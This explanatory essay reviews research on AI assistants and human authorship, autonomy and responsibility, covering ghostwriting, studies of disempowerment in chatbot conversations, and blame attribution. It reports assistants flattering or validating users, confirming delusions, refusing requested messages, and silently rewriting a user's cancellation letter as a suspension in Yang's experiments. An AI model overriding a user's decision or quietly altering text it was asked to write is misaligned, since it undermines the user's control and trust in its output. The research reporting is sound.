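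Researchers deliberately slanted the assistants in all three of these studies, so the results show what a company could do, not how much ordinary products change people's minds. Bias in a model also doesn't always end up in the text people write with it. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes mixed results for gender stereotypes. In one experiment, stories stayed stereotypical even when the model suggested words that went against the stereotype, so the writers must have contributed some of the bias. A German study found no gender bias in students' work, but it also found none in the model's suggestions, so there was no bias for the students to pick up.

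Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before asking AI for help, so he knows the idea started with him. None of these experiments tested how that habit affects opinions, but Röttger's results suggest that it helps with the text. The AI versions changed readers' impressions about half as much when the model started from the writer's full paragraph as when it had only a rating or a list of reasons.

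### Feeling like the author and signing as the author

Researchers call the feeling that something is "mine" psychological ownership. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) explains that a person can have this feeling without any legal right to the thing. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) compared it with what people put in the author field. Thirty people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York and published them on a website. They wrote one themselves, changed up to 30 words of an AI draft for another, chose the third from three AI texts, and simply received the fourth.

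On average, people felt that all three kinds of AI postcard belonged more to the AI than to them. Yet for each kind, only six or seven of the 30 named the AI as an author or co-author, and most of the rest signed with their own names. This mismatch is called the ghostwriter effect. Seventeen of the 30 thought nobody should have to disclose AI help, and one called the AI "really just a tool to say what the writer wants to say". Another expected people to be offended to learn that the sender couldn't be bothered to write.

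Draxler and colleagues repeated the test with 96 new people, who received two AI-written postcards but were told that a human ghostwriter called Sasha had written one of them. This time participants picked the authors from a list that included the AI, and 71 of the 96 named it, about three-quarters compared with under a quarter in the first study. This suggests that many people in the first study hadn't been hiding the AI's role. They may just not have thought of listing software as an author, although the two studies also differed in other ways. Participants' sense of ownership was only weakly related to whom they named.

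Later work has concentrated on the feeling of ownership. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) reviews several studies and tests ways of getting people to write longer instructions. People feel more ownership when AI edits their text than when it writes for them, and when they work its suggestions into the text by hand. In one study, participants accepted lower pay in return for AI help even though it reduced their sense of ownership. Longer instructions can increase that sense, which is reasonable if users have put more of their own thinking into them. But if a tool only makes people type more, they may feel more ownership without contributing more.

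Feeling like the author is also a poor guide to whether the opinion is one's own. Draxler's participants felt little ownership of a complete postcard about sights and food, though it was unlikely to change their convictions. In Bhat's study, participants felt in charge of their essays even though some of the topics came from a slanted assistant. No experiment here compares the two designs directly, but suggestions that arrive a few words at a time may preserve the feeling of authorship and make the influence harder to notice.

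### Secretaries, editors and speechwriters

People have long put their names to words that others wrote. Secretaries turn a few notes into a letter, editors rewrite paragraphs, and speechwriters supply whole arguments. People generally regard a president's speech as the president's own, so it may seem odd to say that Smith's replies aren't his because Grok worked on the sentences.

This is a good answer to the complaint about words. Authorship has never required choosing every word. It is usually enough that a person understands the text, agrees with it and presents it as their own. Smith's claim to the content meets that standard, and his illness gives him a better reason than most people have for not typing everything himself. Whether someone who signs a text must also answer for its mistakes is a separate question about responsibility. The ghostwriter effect isn't unique to AI. Seventeen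 of Draxler's 96 participants did not credit Sasha, and they gave much the same reasons as people who did not credit the AI.

The comparison with human ghostwriters is weaker for opinions. A politician generally chooses a speechwriter who shares her views, knows that the writer has views, and can ask the writer to explain a line. Most of the people in Jakesch's experiment didn't realise their assistant's suggestions favoured one side. A human ghostwriter also works for only a few clients. The three models in Röttger's study came from different companies, yet they changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure and made the writers seem more alike. That is a problem for public debate, even if each writer remains the author of what they sign.

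It is less clear whether human editors are more faithful than models. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models with students revising their own essays, who already knew what they meant. Professional editors sometimes reverse a writer's meaning too. A fairer test would give the same student drafts to copy-editors and models, then ask the students which version preserved their meaning.

The reader's expectations also matter. Listeners know that presidents have speechwriters, so the speech deceives nobody. The project manager's sister did not expect the message she received to be ghostwritten, and a secretary's draft would have misled her just as much.

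If a secretary mishears "now" as "not", the speaker can repeat the word. The woman in pain would have to correct the decoder through the same weak signal that produced the mistake, unless she can confirm or reject a sentence in some other way, such as with an eye movement. Without such a check, she can't really approve what the system attributes to her, and a secretary's letter counts as the employer's because the employer approves it.

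Smith has said he would like a model that "trains on my past writing and answers with my opinions and style". In Draxler's first study, training a model on participants' own writing brought the postcards closer to their style but didn't measurably increase their sense of ownership, though a group of 30 is too small to rule out a modest effect. Because the model Smith wants would learn his opinions from his past writing, it could keep giving his old answers in a convincing version of his voice after he had changed his mind.

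## Do people still make their own decisions when they rely on an assistant?

Bradford Smith mostly used Grok to word things he had already decided to say. Many people turn to an assistant earlier, while still deciding whether to leave a partner or how to answer an angry brother. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the first large-scale study of how such conversations may affect people's judgment. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic.

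### What the researchers looked for

Sharma and colleagues call a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgments don't reflect her own values, or her actions don't fit those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might lead her, without her noticing, to put the economy before the environment. Or she might know what she thinks but, short of time, submit a comment drafted by the assistant that takes a different position.

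A transcript seldom shows what a user really values, so the researchers mostly measured disempowerment potential, the risk that a conversation distorts a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They rated the risk of each kind of distortion from none to severe.

- **Reality distortion potential** is mild if the assistant lets a wrong statistic pass, and severe if it confirms a delusion.
- **Value judgment distortion potential** is moderate if a user regularly asks the assistant to settle what is right or wrong, and severe if they leave their moral judgment to it altogether.
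- **Action distortion potential** is mild if a user asks whether to send a message now, and severe if they hand over many decisions in different parts of life.

Following someone else's judgment is disempowering only if it leads to false beliefs or to judgments and actions at odds with the person's values. Patients follow doctors and children follow parents, often sensibly. Losing a skill is not disempowering by itself either. Someone who relies on GPS and forgets how to navigate by the stars can still go where she wants. But losing the ability to tell how a friend is feeling would be disempowering, because she needs it to treat the friend as she means to.

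The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that they expected to make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it in daily life, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

To protect users' privacy, AI models did the reading, using a method called Clio:

1. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, removed conversations with almost no bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims.
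2. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for each kind of potential and each amplifying factor. Where it found moderate or severe potential, it also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened, such as regret.
3. Opus described what the user and the assistant had done.
4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group for the researchers.

Over 95% of the ratings were within one level of the human ratings. This is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale, since a "severe" rating counts as agreement even if the human chose "moderate".

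### How often did it happen?

Severe potential was rare. The table gives approximate rates from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| What the researchers rated | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
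| User vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |

Action distortion was the most common kind of distortion at the two lower levels of severity and the least common at the highest. Many people ask Claude what to do about a particular matter, but very few ask it to run their lives. The other amplifying factors were rarer than vulnerability, with severe attachment appearing in about one conversation in 1,200 and severe dependence in about one in 2,500.

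The rate varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5% of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which came up in about 40% of all conversations. An overall average is therefore a poor estimate of the risk to someone who uses Claude mainly to discuss her marriage.

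Low rates can still mean large numbers. Sharma and colleagues imagine a chatbot that has 100 million conversations a day. If its rates matched Claude's, which they might not, about 76,000 of those conversations would have severe reality distortion potential, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. The researchers analyzed each conversation separately, so they can't tell how many people this would affect. The 76,000 conversations could involve the same people every day, or nearly 28 million people who each have one such conversation a year. A single bad conversation may do little harm, but someone who has one every day could be in serious trouble.

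Rare events are also easy to overcount. The severe rate for reality distortion amounts to about 1,140 conversations in the sample. If Opus had wrongly given that rating to one conversation in 2,000, a hypothetical error rate, it would have produced 750 severe ratings by mistake. The researchers warn against treating their figures as precise. They could also have undercounted, because the first screening missed just over a tenth of the conversations it should have kept.

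### Messages that people regretted

When users handed over actions, Claude most often wrote complete messages for them. In one group of conversations, people came back 50 to 100 times or more for romantic messages. Claude included emojis and advised them how many hours to wait before sending. These users appeared to use the messages with few or no changes. In other conversations, Claude called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic", or confirmed users' elaborate theories about who was spying on them.

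The people in these conversations actively asked Claude what to do and had it write the message, and they seldom objected to the result. Anthropic describes them as voluntarily giving up their judgment. That seems fair for someone who wants help with a dating profile, but less so for a person in crisis who says she can't decide anything and just cries. The potential for disempowerment was more common where any of the amplifying factors was more severe, though the study can't show that the factors caused it.

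Some conversations contained signs of actual harm. About one in 5,600 showed a user who had acted against their own values, and about one in 2,100 a user who had adopted a false belief. In roughly 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude wrote or coached to partners, former partners or relatives, and then regretted it. They made remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". (The phrases come from model-written summaries and may not be the users' exact words.)

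These users had pressed send, so they had some control over what they did, but they did not endorse it afterwards. But regret is an imperfect sign of lost autonomy. People also regret messages they wrote themselves when a quarrel goes badly, and someone who won back a former partner with a message Claude scripted would have had little reason to regret it. Most of the people who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret, since they still held them. Others may have regretted a decision a month later and never told Claude. Sharma and colleagues therefore regard their rates of actual harm as a lower bound, though the rates would be too high if many users regretted only how things turned out.

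### Why users rated these conversations highly

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. Sharma and colleagues used the same method on more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings fell below average where there were signs that users had acted or judged against their own values, but stayed above average where users had adopted false beliefs.

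This doesn't prove that people like being disempowered. They rated whole conversations without seeing an alternative answer, and many of the conversations may simply have been helpful. *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) provides a better comparison. The researchers showed 200 people pairs of answers to personal questions. One answer gave a verdict, and the other came from a model trained to leave more of the judgment to the user. People preferred the verdict, but when asked which answer would help them "develop their own interpretation", they chose the other.

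The ratings matter because developers use people's preferences to train assistants, often through a preference model, which predicts how much people will like an answer. To test whether such a model favours disempowering answers, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts that were likely to draw them out. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers had a preference model pick the best from larger and larger samples of these answers. The share of disempowering answers among its picks should have risen with sample size if the model favoured them, and fallen if it disfavoured them.

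The share barely changed in either direction. The preference model was therefore better than the raw ratings might suggest, but using it to select answers would not remove the problem. This is one reason to consider changes to training. The result is only a rough guide, because the prompts were not typical of real use and the model that judged the answers was inconsistent.

Moderate or severe potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, rising sharply around June 2025 but staying below 10%. This was partly because people discussed more personal topics, but the rate also rose within those topics. Anthropic released two new models at about the same time, but the rise was too gradual for the releases alone to explain it. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude. As Claude made fewer basic mistakes, people would have had less reason to report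 them, so personal conversations could have made up a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common. People who choose to rate conversations are also a self-selected group.

### Do people notice how much they hand over?

Cheng and colleagues found a similar rise in 140,834 messages that 52 Americans had sent to ChatGPT or Claude since December 2022. The share of "oracle" requests, which ask an AI to supply an interpretation, verdict, decision or message, rose steadily. "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is an oracle request, whereas asking what might make a manager's criticism fair is a request for help with thinking. Oracle requests include trivial ones, such as asking for a text to say one can't make it to dinner, so the rise doesn't by itself show a rise in harm.

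The participants misjudged how they used AI. They thought making decisions for them was the AI's fourth most common role, but it was the most common. Only 12 of the 52 correctly named the role they used most. After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, while 25 thought the amount was about right. One felt "a little gross" about how often they had asked what to do. All were regular users of AI for personal matters, and most people eligible for the study didn't complete it, so the figures don't describe AI users in general.

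A broader sample is more reassuring. Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups each study about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford University group found that over half the conversations involved handing over consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect others or are hard to undo. But in almost three out of four conversations the user decided where the work was going, and most users reworked Claude's output before using it. The earlier, less reassuring finding could also be true, because the same person can direct Claude closely on a legal letter and later ask it whether her boyfriend loves her.

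### Does delegation feed on itself?

Neither study explains why people would hand over more as time goes on. A simple loop might:

1. A person delegates a decision, and the result is good.
2. She trusts the assistant more, and sees less point in working things out for herself.
3. She delegates more decisions and gets less practice at making them.
4. Her own judgment becomes weaker or less confident, which makes it more sensible to delegate the next one.

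In this account, the process happens because the assistant gives good advice. If it kept sending the project manager to bad restaurants, she would soon go back to choosing her own. As long as it chooses well, each decision to rely on it is reasonable, and she never decides to stop choosing for herself.

One objection is that people have always handed over mental work. They use calculators, follow maps and hire accountants, and few of them want to do long division again. Someone who spends less time choosing restaurants has more time for her father. Even if the loop exists, it needn't continue until she delegates everything. She might delegate half of her small decisions and stay at that level for years.

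The objection holds for most everyday tasks, but it is weaker for a general assistant than for a calculator. People use a calculator only for arithmetic, but they can ask an assistant what to do about almost anything. An assistant's mistakes can also be harder to notice. A driver with a bad map finds out on reaching the wrong town, while a person who accepts a slightly wrong recommendation about a job may never find out that another would have suited her better.

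Experiments have tested parts of the loop. Cheng and colleagues analysed a three-week study in which 1,015 Americans regularly talked to a chatbot that affirmed them, one that contradicted them, or a balanced one. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the affirming chatbot, 5.5% to the contradicting one and 4.4% to the balanced one. They rose over the three weeks with the affirming chatbot, while the smaller rise with the balanced one could have been chance. So an assistant's behaviour can affect how much people hand over, though the difference was only about one message in a hundred. The study didn't vary the quality of the chatbots' advice, so it didn't test the first step of the loop.

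*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* offers some support for the link between delegation and practice, since people who lost an AI's help solved fewer problems than people who never had it. However, they were solving set problems rather than making decisions about a marriage or a career. None of these experiments tested whether weaker judgment then leads people to delegate more.

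Other evidence suggests that the loop is not inevitable. *The Social Consequences of AI Delegation* (2026) cites decades of automation research in which people sometimes relied on machines too much, but also used them too little or rejected them after seeing an error. One of Cheng's participants let AI make decisions when under stress, then went back to working things out alone when life returned to normal. In an Anthropic survey (2026), people who used Claude in the most automated way expected to hand over more tasks in the next year and were the most optimistic about it. That fits the loop, but enthusiasm for AI might lead people both to automate more and to expect to hand over more.

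People who delegate successfully are quite likely to delegate more, since people tend to repeat what works. It is much less certain whether this gradually weakens their judgment about their own lives, and nobody has followed users for long enough to find out.

### When an earlier decision gets in the way of a new one

The model Smith wanted could have kept relying on opinions he had since dropped. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) studied a similar problem in long conversations, which Yang calls relational schema lock-in. It occurs when an assistant builds a picture of a user from earlier exchanges and lets that picture override a new instruction without the user's permission.

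Yang first collected 118 public reports of related behaviour. In one, a user asked for a last image prompt, and the assistant refused because the user had already announced several "final" attempts that day. It called the requests procrastination. Another user, a programmer who wanted to learn, had told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When he later asked for some, it declined, and he was delighted. Unlike the first user, he had given the assistant the authority to hold him to his rule.

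To test this, Yang had six AI models discuss a staffing decision with a simulated executive who had removed a senior employee, Alex. After ten rounds, the executive reversed course without giving a reason. For example, if the conversation had supported the removal, the executive asked for an email offering Alex the job back. The models wrote the requested text in 197 of 270 runs. GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45 of its runs, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in four. Five of the models also received the same requests without the earlier conversation and wrote the text all 130 times, so that conversation must have caused most of the resistance.

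Of the 197 texts the model wrote, 71 contained changes that nobody had asked for, such as added apologies. In a second scenario, a founder decided during the conversation not to take a company public and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did this properly. Another 36 were emails that described the plan as only paused or delayed, and in the other 45 the model withheld the email.

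Some resistance from an assistant may be welcome. A colleague who had heard the executive argue against Alex for an hour would probably ask what had changed, and she could answer and go ahead. If an assistant alters her email instead, she has to discover the change herself. The doctors of the Dutch Parkinson's patient had reason to put his earlier choice first because mania had impaired his later judgment. A user's change of mind alone gives an assistant no such reason. Newer models have replaced the ones Yang tested and may behave differently.

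Yang then tested what people do with an altered text. In a fictional scenario, 360 Americans chose to invest $10,000 in a startup and worked with an assistant on a letter recommending it to others. Later, another investor pulled out. The participants chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement explaining why, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. The assistant's replies were all scripted. For 60 people, it wrote the letter as asked, and 53 of them sent it. For another 60, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without mentioning the change. Of these, 45 sent the suspension letter, seven had it corrected and sent a cancellation, and eight sent nothing.

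Participants who received the altered letter were no more likely to say that the assistant had questioned their decision than those who received the right one. When the assistant instead openly objected to the decision or questioned it, only about half to three-fifths of participants sent a letter, but every letter they sent was a cancellation.

Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend the investment, so it would be too strong to say that the assistant overrode 75% of people. These 34 may have found the letter persuasive, or adjusted their account to match what they had sent. Many people had no strong commitment to cancelling an imaginary investment, since 26 of the 60 who got the right letter also ended up favouring suspension. The clearest cases of the assistant overriding someone are the 11 people who sent a suspension letter and still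 said they wanted to cancel. They make up 18% of the group, which is a lot given that the full letter appeared on the screen.

### Approving a decision and making one

Everyone who received the altered letter had the final say: they couldn't edit it directly, but they could ask for changes or hold it back. Companies often say this kind of approval keeps a person in control. If control means carrying out the decision they had just made, approval failed for most people who relied on it in Yang's experiment.

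People who rely on an assistant may stop checking what it does. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners who use AI agents described clicking through familiar permission requests and skipping reviews when they were short of time. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. Polished output may also discourage checking. Anthropic analysed 9,830 Claude conversations from January 2026, and The Decoder reports that users were less likely to check polished output for errors. The study covered only what people did in the chat, so some may have checked the work elsewhere.

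Even a user who approves carefully can leave much of a decision to the assistant. Suppose the project manager asks her assistant to find a care home for her father. It compares eleven, recommends one with sensible reasons, and she says yes. She has only judged whether that one proposal was acceptable. Making the decision herself would have meant working out what matters most, finding out what was available, and comparing the homes. The writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed were in much the same position with their assistant's suggestions.

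By Sharma and colleagues' definition, she may not be disempowered. If the home is as good as she believes and the choice fits her values, nothing is distorted. Because their definition concerns how things turn out, it can't measure how much of the decision she made.

Directors often approve their staff's recommendations, and people still regard the decisions as the directors' own. But a good director has usually set the aim, knows how her staff work, and sends back proposals she doubts. The project manager could do much the same. If she tells the assistant that her father must be able to walk to his friends' houses, asks which homes it ruled out, and visits two of them, the choice is more fully hers, even if she ends up with its first recommendation.

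If she accepts a hundred proposals in a row, a record of her approvals wouldn't show whether the assistant is very good or she has stopped reading them. One way to find out would be to slip in a proposal that breaks a condition she has set, such as a home an hour's drive from her father's friends, and see whether she objects. Whether she is reading the proposals hardly matters for printer ink, because she can return the wrong cartridge, but it matters for her father's home because he can't easily move again.

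## Who is responsible for what a person and an assistant do together?

Suppose the project manager has given her assistant standing permission to answer routine questions from clients. At breakfast one day, the assistant hears her tell her husband she is worried that her colleague Omar might have a drinking problem. That afternoon, a client asks why a report Omar is writing is late, and the assistant replies that he has a drinking problem. In fact, Omar has the flu. The client asks for somebody else, and Omar loses the project.

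Several people and companies helped cause this. She gave the permission and made the remark, the provider built a system that could pass it on, and the client believed it. **Causal responsibility** only means having contributed to an outcome, so even lightning can have it. **Moral responsibility** means other people may fairly praise or blame someone. It usually requires some control over what happened and some idea of what might follow. **Legal responsibility** means a court can punish someone or make them pay. An employer may have to pay for a driver's mistake without having done anything wrong. Similarly, if a device can infringe a patient's rights at all, it need not be to blame when it does.

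Whether the project manager is responsible also depends on which act we mean. She didn't write the message about Omar, but she decided to let the assistant answer clients. Similarly, someone who lends a friend her car isn't responsible for every turn he takes, but she is responsible for lending it if she knew he couldn't drive.

### The responsibility gap

If she didn't write the message and nobody at the provider had ever heard of Omar, there may be no one to blame for it. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave this worry its name. The argument runs roughly as follows:

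1. The maker or operator of a machine is responsible for what it does only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. Nobody can fully predict how a machine that learns will behave, not even its maker.
3. So neither the maker nor the operator is responsible for behaviour they could not have predicted.
4. Society must therefore stop using such machines, which Matthias thinks unrealistic, or accept harms for which traditional ideas of responsibility provide no one to blame.

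A responsibility gap is a harm for which no one seems to meet the conditions for blame. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* distinguishes this from simply not knowing who did something. Investigation can't close a responsibility gap, because there is no culprit to find.

The weak point is the inference that if behaviour is unpredictable, no one is responsible for it. A dog's owner can't predict which visitor it will bite, but she knows that dogs bite, and people blame her if she leaves the gate open. Likewise, the provider could easily have foreseen that an assistant which hears private conversations and writes to clients would one day repeat something private, even though it couldn't have foreseen a message about Omar.

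Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap. On this kind of view, designers answer for failures they should have anticipated, providers for testing the product and describing it honestly, and users for what they permit and for paying attention. Some philosophers think these shares account for all the responsibility.

That is probably true of most harms assistants cause today, but it can't be true of all of them. If designers, providers and users all took reasonable care and something nobody could have expected still went wrong, nobody would be to blame. People already accept this about some accidents. But Omar would still have lost his project, so somebody should have to compensate him, and a society can decide in advance who that will be. Sharing responsibility among more people also has a practical drawback, because each of them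 can more easily blame the others.

### Whom do BCI users blame?

For *What is it like to use a BCI?*, Kögel, Jox and Friedrich (2020) interviewed nine people with physical impairments who had taken part in BCI research. The eight who had managed to operate a BCI felt that they were the ones acting, partly because the system usually did what they had in mind and partly because they thought of it as a tool.

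Nicole, who controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in her brain, went furthest in claiming the device's actions as her own. On about the second day of training, she switched from talking about the arm to saying "I moved my arm". But she didn't take the blame when it failed. More often than not, she said, the technical team had to find a fault in the training, the hardware or the software, because her brain was working as it should. Neil, the other person with a robotic arm, admitted that tiredness affected his results but also blamed poor programming and overheating robots.

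The people who blamed themselves used devices that were less like a limb. Walter and Wolfgang wore caps of electrodes to operate email and painting programs. Walter was the user who got cross with himself over a wrong command, though he estimated that the system carried out his commands about 95% of the time. Wolfgang said "it is on me", reasoning that the computer doesn't make mistakes on purpose.

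Wolfgang's conclusion doesn't follow. A computer can cause an error without meaning to, and so can the engineers who set it up. In a system like his, letters or icons flash on a screen while the user attends to one of them. About 300 milliseconds after that one flashes, the brain produces a characteristic response, which the software tries to detect. A wrong letter may appear because the user's attention wandered, the measurement was poor, or the software had too little time. The user sees the same wrong letter in each case. Wolfgang later mentioned all three explanations, and on another day he blamed a noisy building site.

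So self-blame may sometimes be accurate, but these users had no reliable way to tell when. Feeling in control isn't reliable evidence either. When Vlek and colleagues gave people a sham BCI for controlling a virtual hand, they still reported a strong sense of control. Self-blame can also cause the next error. Robert, who trained with an exoskeleton, found that if he worried about why a command had gone wrong, the next one went wrong too. Rudi, who raced in BCI competitions, said in roughly these words that users had to be "completely dead inside" while training, since any emotion could disturb the signal.

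Credit was just as hard to assign. Nicole thought she received too much of it, because thousands of scientists had made the arm possible and she was "just a cog in the wheel". Some patients would also rather be blamed for their actions than have the blame go to a device. *Using brain-computer interfaces* (Kögel, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which Klein and colleagues asked 15 people with ordinary brain stimulators about closed-loop devices. One concern was that others might hold the device responsible for what a patient did or expressed. If everyone attributes a person's anger to her stimulator, she avoids blame, but her anger isn't taken seriously.

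### Can someone act without moving?

Nicole says that she moved the arm, though her own body stayed still. She is right according to the theory most philosophers start from, which says that an event is someone's action if her intention causes it in the right way. The phrase "in the right way" excludes cases like a man who means to shoot a sheriff but becomes so nervous that his finger cramps and he fires by accident. Nicole intended the arm to move and imagined a movement to make it happen, so she acted. Walter also acted when he picked a letter by attending to it. But if a system monitors a worker's brain and sounds an alarm when her attention drifts, the alarm isn't her action, because she never intended it.

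Control matters as well as intention. A person can control an event by starting it, steering it while it happens, or stopping it. Engineers are working on BCIs that predict what the user wants and begin the movement themselves, which may leave her able only to stop it. There is a good case that this is too little control to make the movement her action, though she may be responsible for failing to stop it.

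A user who gives an assistant standing permission to send messages is in much the same position, since she neither starts nor steers each message. Yet a driver going from Paris to Rome doesn't consciously decide on each gear change, and the whole drive is still her action because she intended the journey. Similarly, a reply telling a client that the report will arrive on Thursday is plausibly the project manager's own act, because she meant such replies to go out. This reasoning doesn't cover the message about Omar, which was never part of her plan.

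Criminal law is poorly suited to BCIs. The US Model Penal Code, a model statute for American states, and German legal doctrine define an act as a willed movement of the body. Read literally, this definition would excuse someone who deliberately used a brain-controlled robot to hit a person across the room. *When Thinking is Doing* recommends generally treating BCI-mediated action as ordinary action and widening the legal definition to include it. Users would then be answerable for some mental acts, which the law does not otherwise cover. This seems fair for a deliberate command, but not for a stray thought that a decoder picked up.

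### In the loop and out of it

In *The Effects of Closed-Loop Medical Devices on the Autonomy and Accountability*, Kellmeyer, Cochrane and colleagues (2016) ask what a patient should be held responsible for when an implant adapts to her. They compare two ways of protecting someone with epilepsy.

If an implant shows a patient her risk of a seizure as a traffic light, she is in the loop. If she sees a red light, climbs a ladder anyway and falls on somebody, she may be morally and legally accountable, because she could have stayed on the ground. If the implant instead stimulates her brain without telling her anything, she is out of the loop. She bears some responsibility for having consented to the implant, but none for a particular seizure that it misses. Responsibility for that seizure might fall on the programmer, the company or the regulator that approved the device. Kellmeyer and colleagues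 fear that responsibility could become so diffuse that nobody is accountable, which they call an accountability gap.

Implanted defibrillators, which shock the heart when they detect a dangerous rhythm, already raise the question of who is responsible. In observational studies, up to 13% of patients received unnecessary shocks because the algorithm misclassified their heart rhythm. Patients can't prevent these shocks, so they can't be accountable for the consequences.

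Kellmeyer and colleagues conclude that the more a person is in the loop, the more autonomy and responsibility she has. This is convincing if the information she receives helps her decide. But it would be harsh to hold Patient 3, whose light was nearly always red, accountable for ignoring one more warning. A company could also add a warning mainly to protect itself, which would give the patient more responsibility but not much more control. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame when a machine fails, as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

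### Less credit and no less blame

Bradford Smith accepted responsibility for replies that Grok had drafted. Other people seem to agree that users should take responsibility for what an AI drafts for them, at least when something goes wrong. In *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore between July and September 2023.

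Each participant read about Robin, who published a blog post after skimming it. In some versions, Robin wrote the post by hand using information from the internet. In others, Robin used an ordinary language model such as ChatGPT, or a personalised one trained on Robin's earlier writing. The post was full of either helpful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100. The table shows how AI use changed the average rating compared with writing by hand. Differences in bold are unlikely to be due to chance.

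| Country | Credit, ordinary model | Credit, personalised model | Blame, ordinary model | Blame, personalised model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | **−18.5** | −4.2 | **+11.4** | **+13.2** |
| United States | **−24.7** | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | **−11.8** | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Using an ordinary model reduced Robin's credit by 0.59 standard deviations in China, 0.74 in the United Kingdom and 0.96 in the United States, effects that researchers usually call medium to large. Using AI didn't reliably reduce blame anywhere, and British participants blamed Robin more for using it, by 0.67 standard deviations with the ordinary model and 0.78 with the personalised one. Singapore isn't in the table because a programming error made the data unusable for the group that was supposed to read about handwritten posts, but participants there gave Robin 17.6 points more credit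 for using the personalised model than the ordinary one.

Personalisation also restored much of the lost credit in the United Kingdom and the United States, but Chinese participants did not clearly distinguish between the two models. *Personalizing AI Art Boosts Credit, Not Beauty* found a similar benefit for paintings in two studies with 774 British participants. So the model Smith wants, trained on his own writing, might earn him more credit from readers, whether or not it made him feel more like the author.

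The asymmetry has a reasonable explanation, even if it looks unfair. People earn credit through effort, skill or originality, which AI may replace, but they can be blamed for carelessness alone. "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility," one American participant wrote. Robin skimmed the post in every version, so the experiment can't show how people would judge someone who checked the text carefully but missed a subtle error. It also used a single story, at a time when far fewer people had used these models. If the pattern holds, it gives people a reason to hide their use of AI, since admitting it reduces their credit and doesn't excuse their mistakes.

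People do blame users less in other situations. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 British and American adults a story in which an AI hacks bank accounts. When the user had told it to do so, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked it to make money and the AI chose hacking on its own, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The scores barely changed when the AI had also chosen the goal. In another experiment, participants saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause when the developer was mentioned.

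Robin could have read the post properly before publishing it, but the person who asked for money never saw the plan. This may explain why Robin kept the blame while the other person escaped much of it. By this standard, the project manager would receive fairly little blame for the message about Omar.

### Where does the AI's blame go?

An AI has no money and can't be a defendant, so a jury can't assign it any legal fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied how jurors reassign the blame they would have put on the AI in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026). They used 199 Americans as mock jurors, who each judged two of four cases, such as one in which an AI deleted a business's data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company running the AI, the user and the AI itself. Then they learned that the AI could not legally bear any fault, and divided it again.

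Of the 190 people whose answers passed a check, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. People also differed in how they reassigned fault. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three jurors started from the same percentages but changed them in different ways.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All three, at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror P167, afterwards | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
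| Juror P099, afterwards | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror P033, afterwards | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

P167 gave the company all of the AI's share of the blame. P099 raised everyone's share in proportion. P033 blamed the company less than before and more than doubled the victim's share, although the victim had done nothing new.

In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the user, the victim or both. If raising everyone's share in proportion counts as fair, the user, the victim or both still received too much in 26 of 95. The higher figure assumes that a company should absorb all the blame for its AI, as an employer does for an employee's negligence at work. Nguyen and colleagues find support for that assumption in law and policy but don't fully commit to it. Unlike real jurors, the participants didn't hear from lawyers or deliberate with each other.

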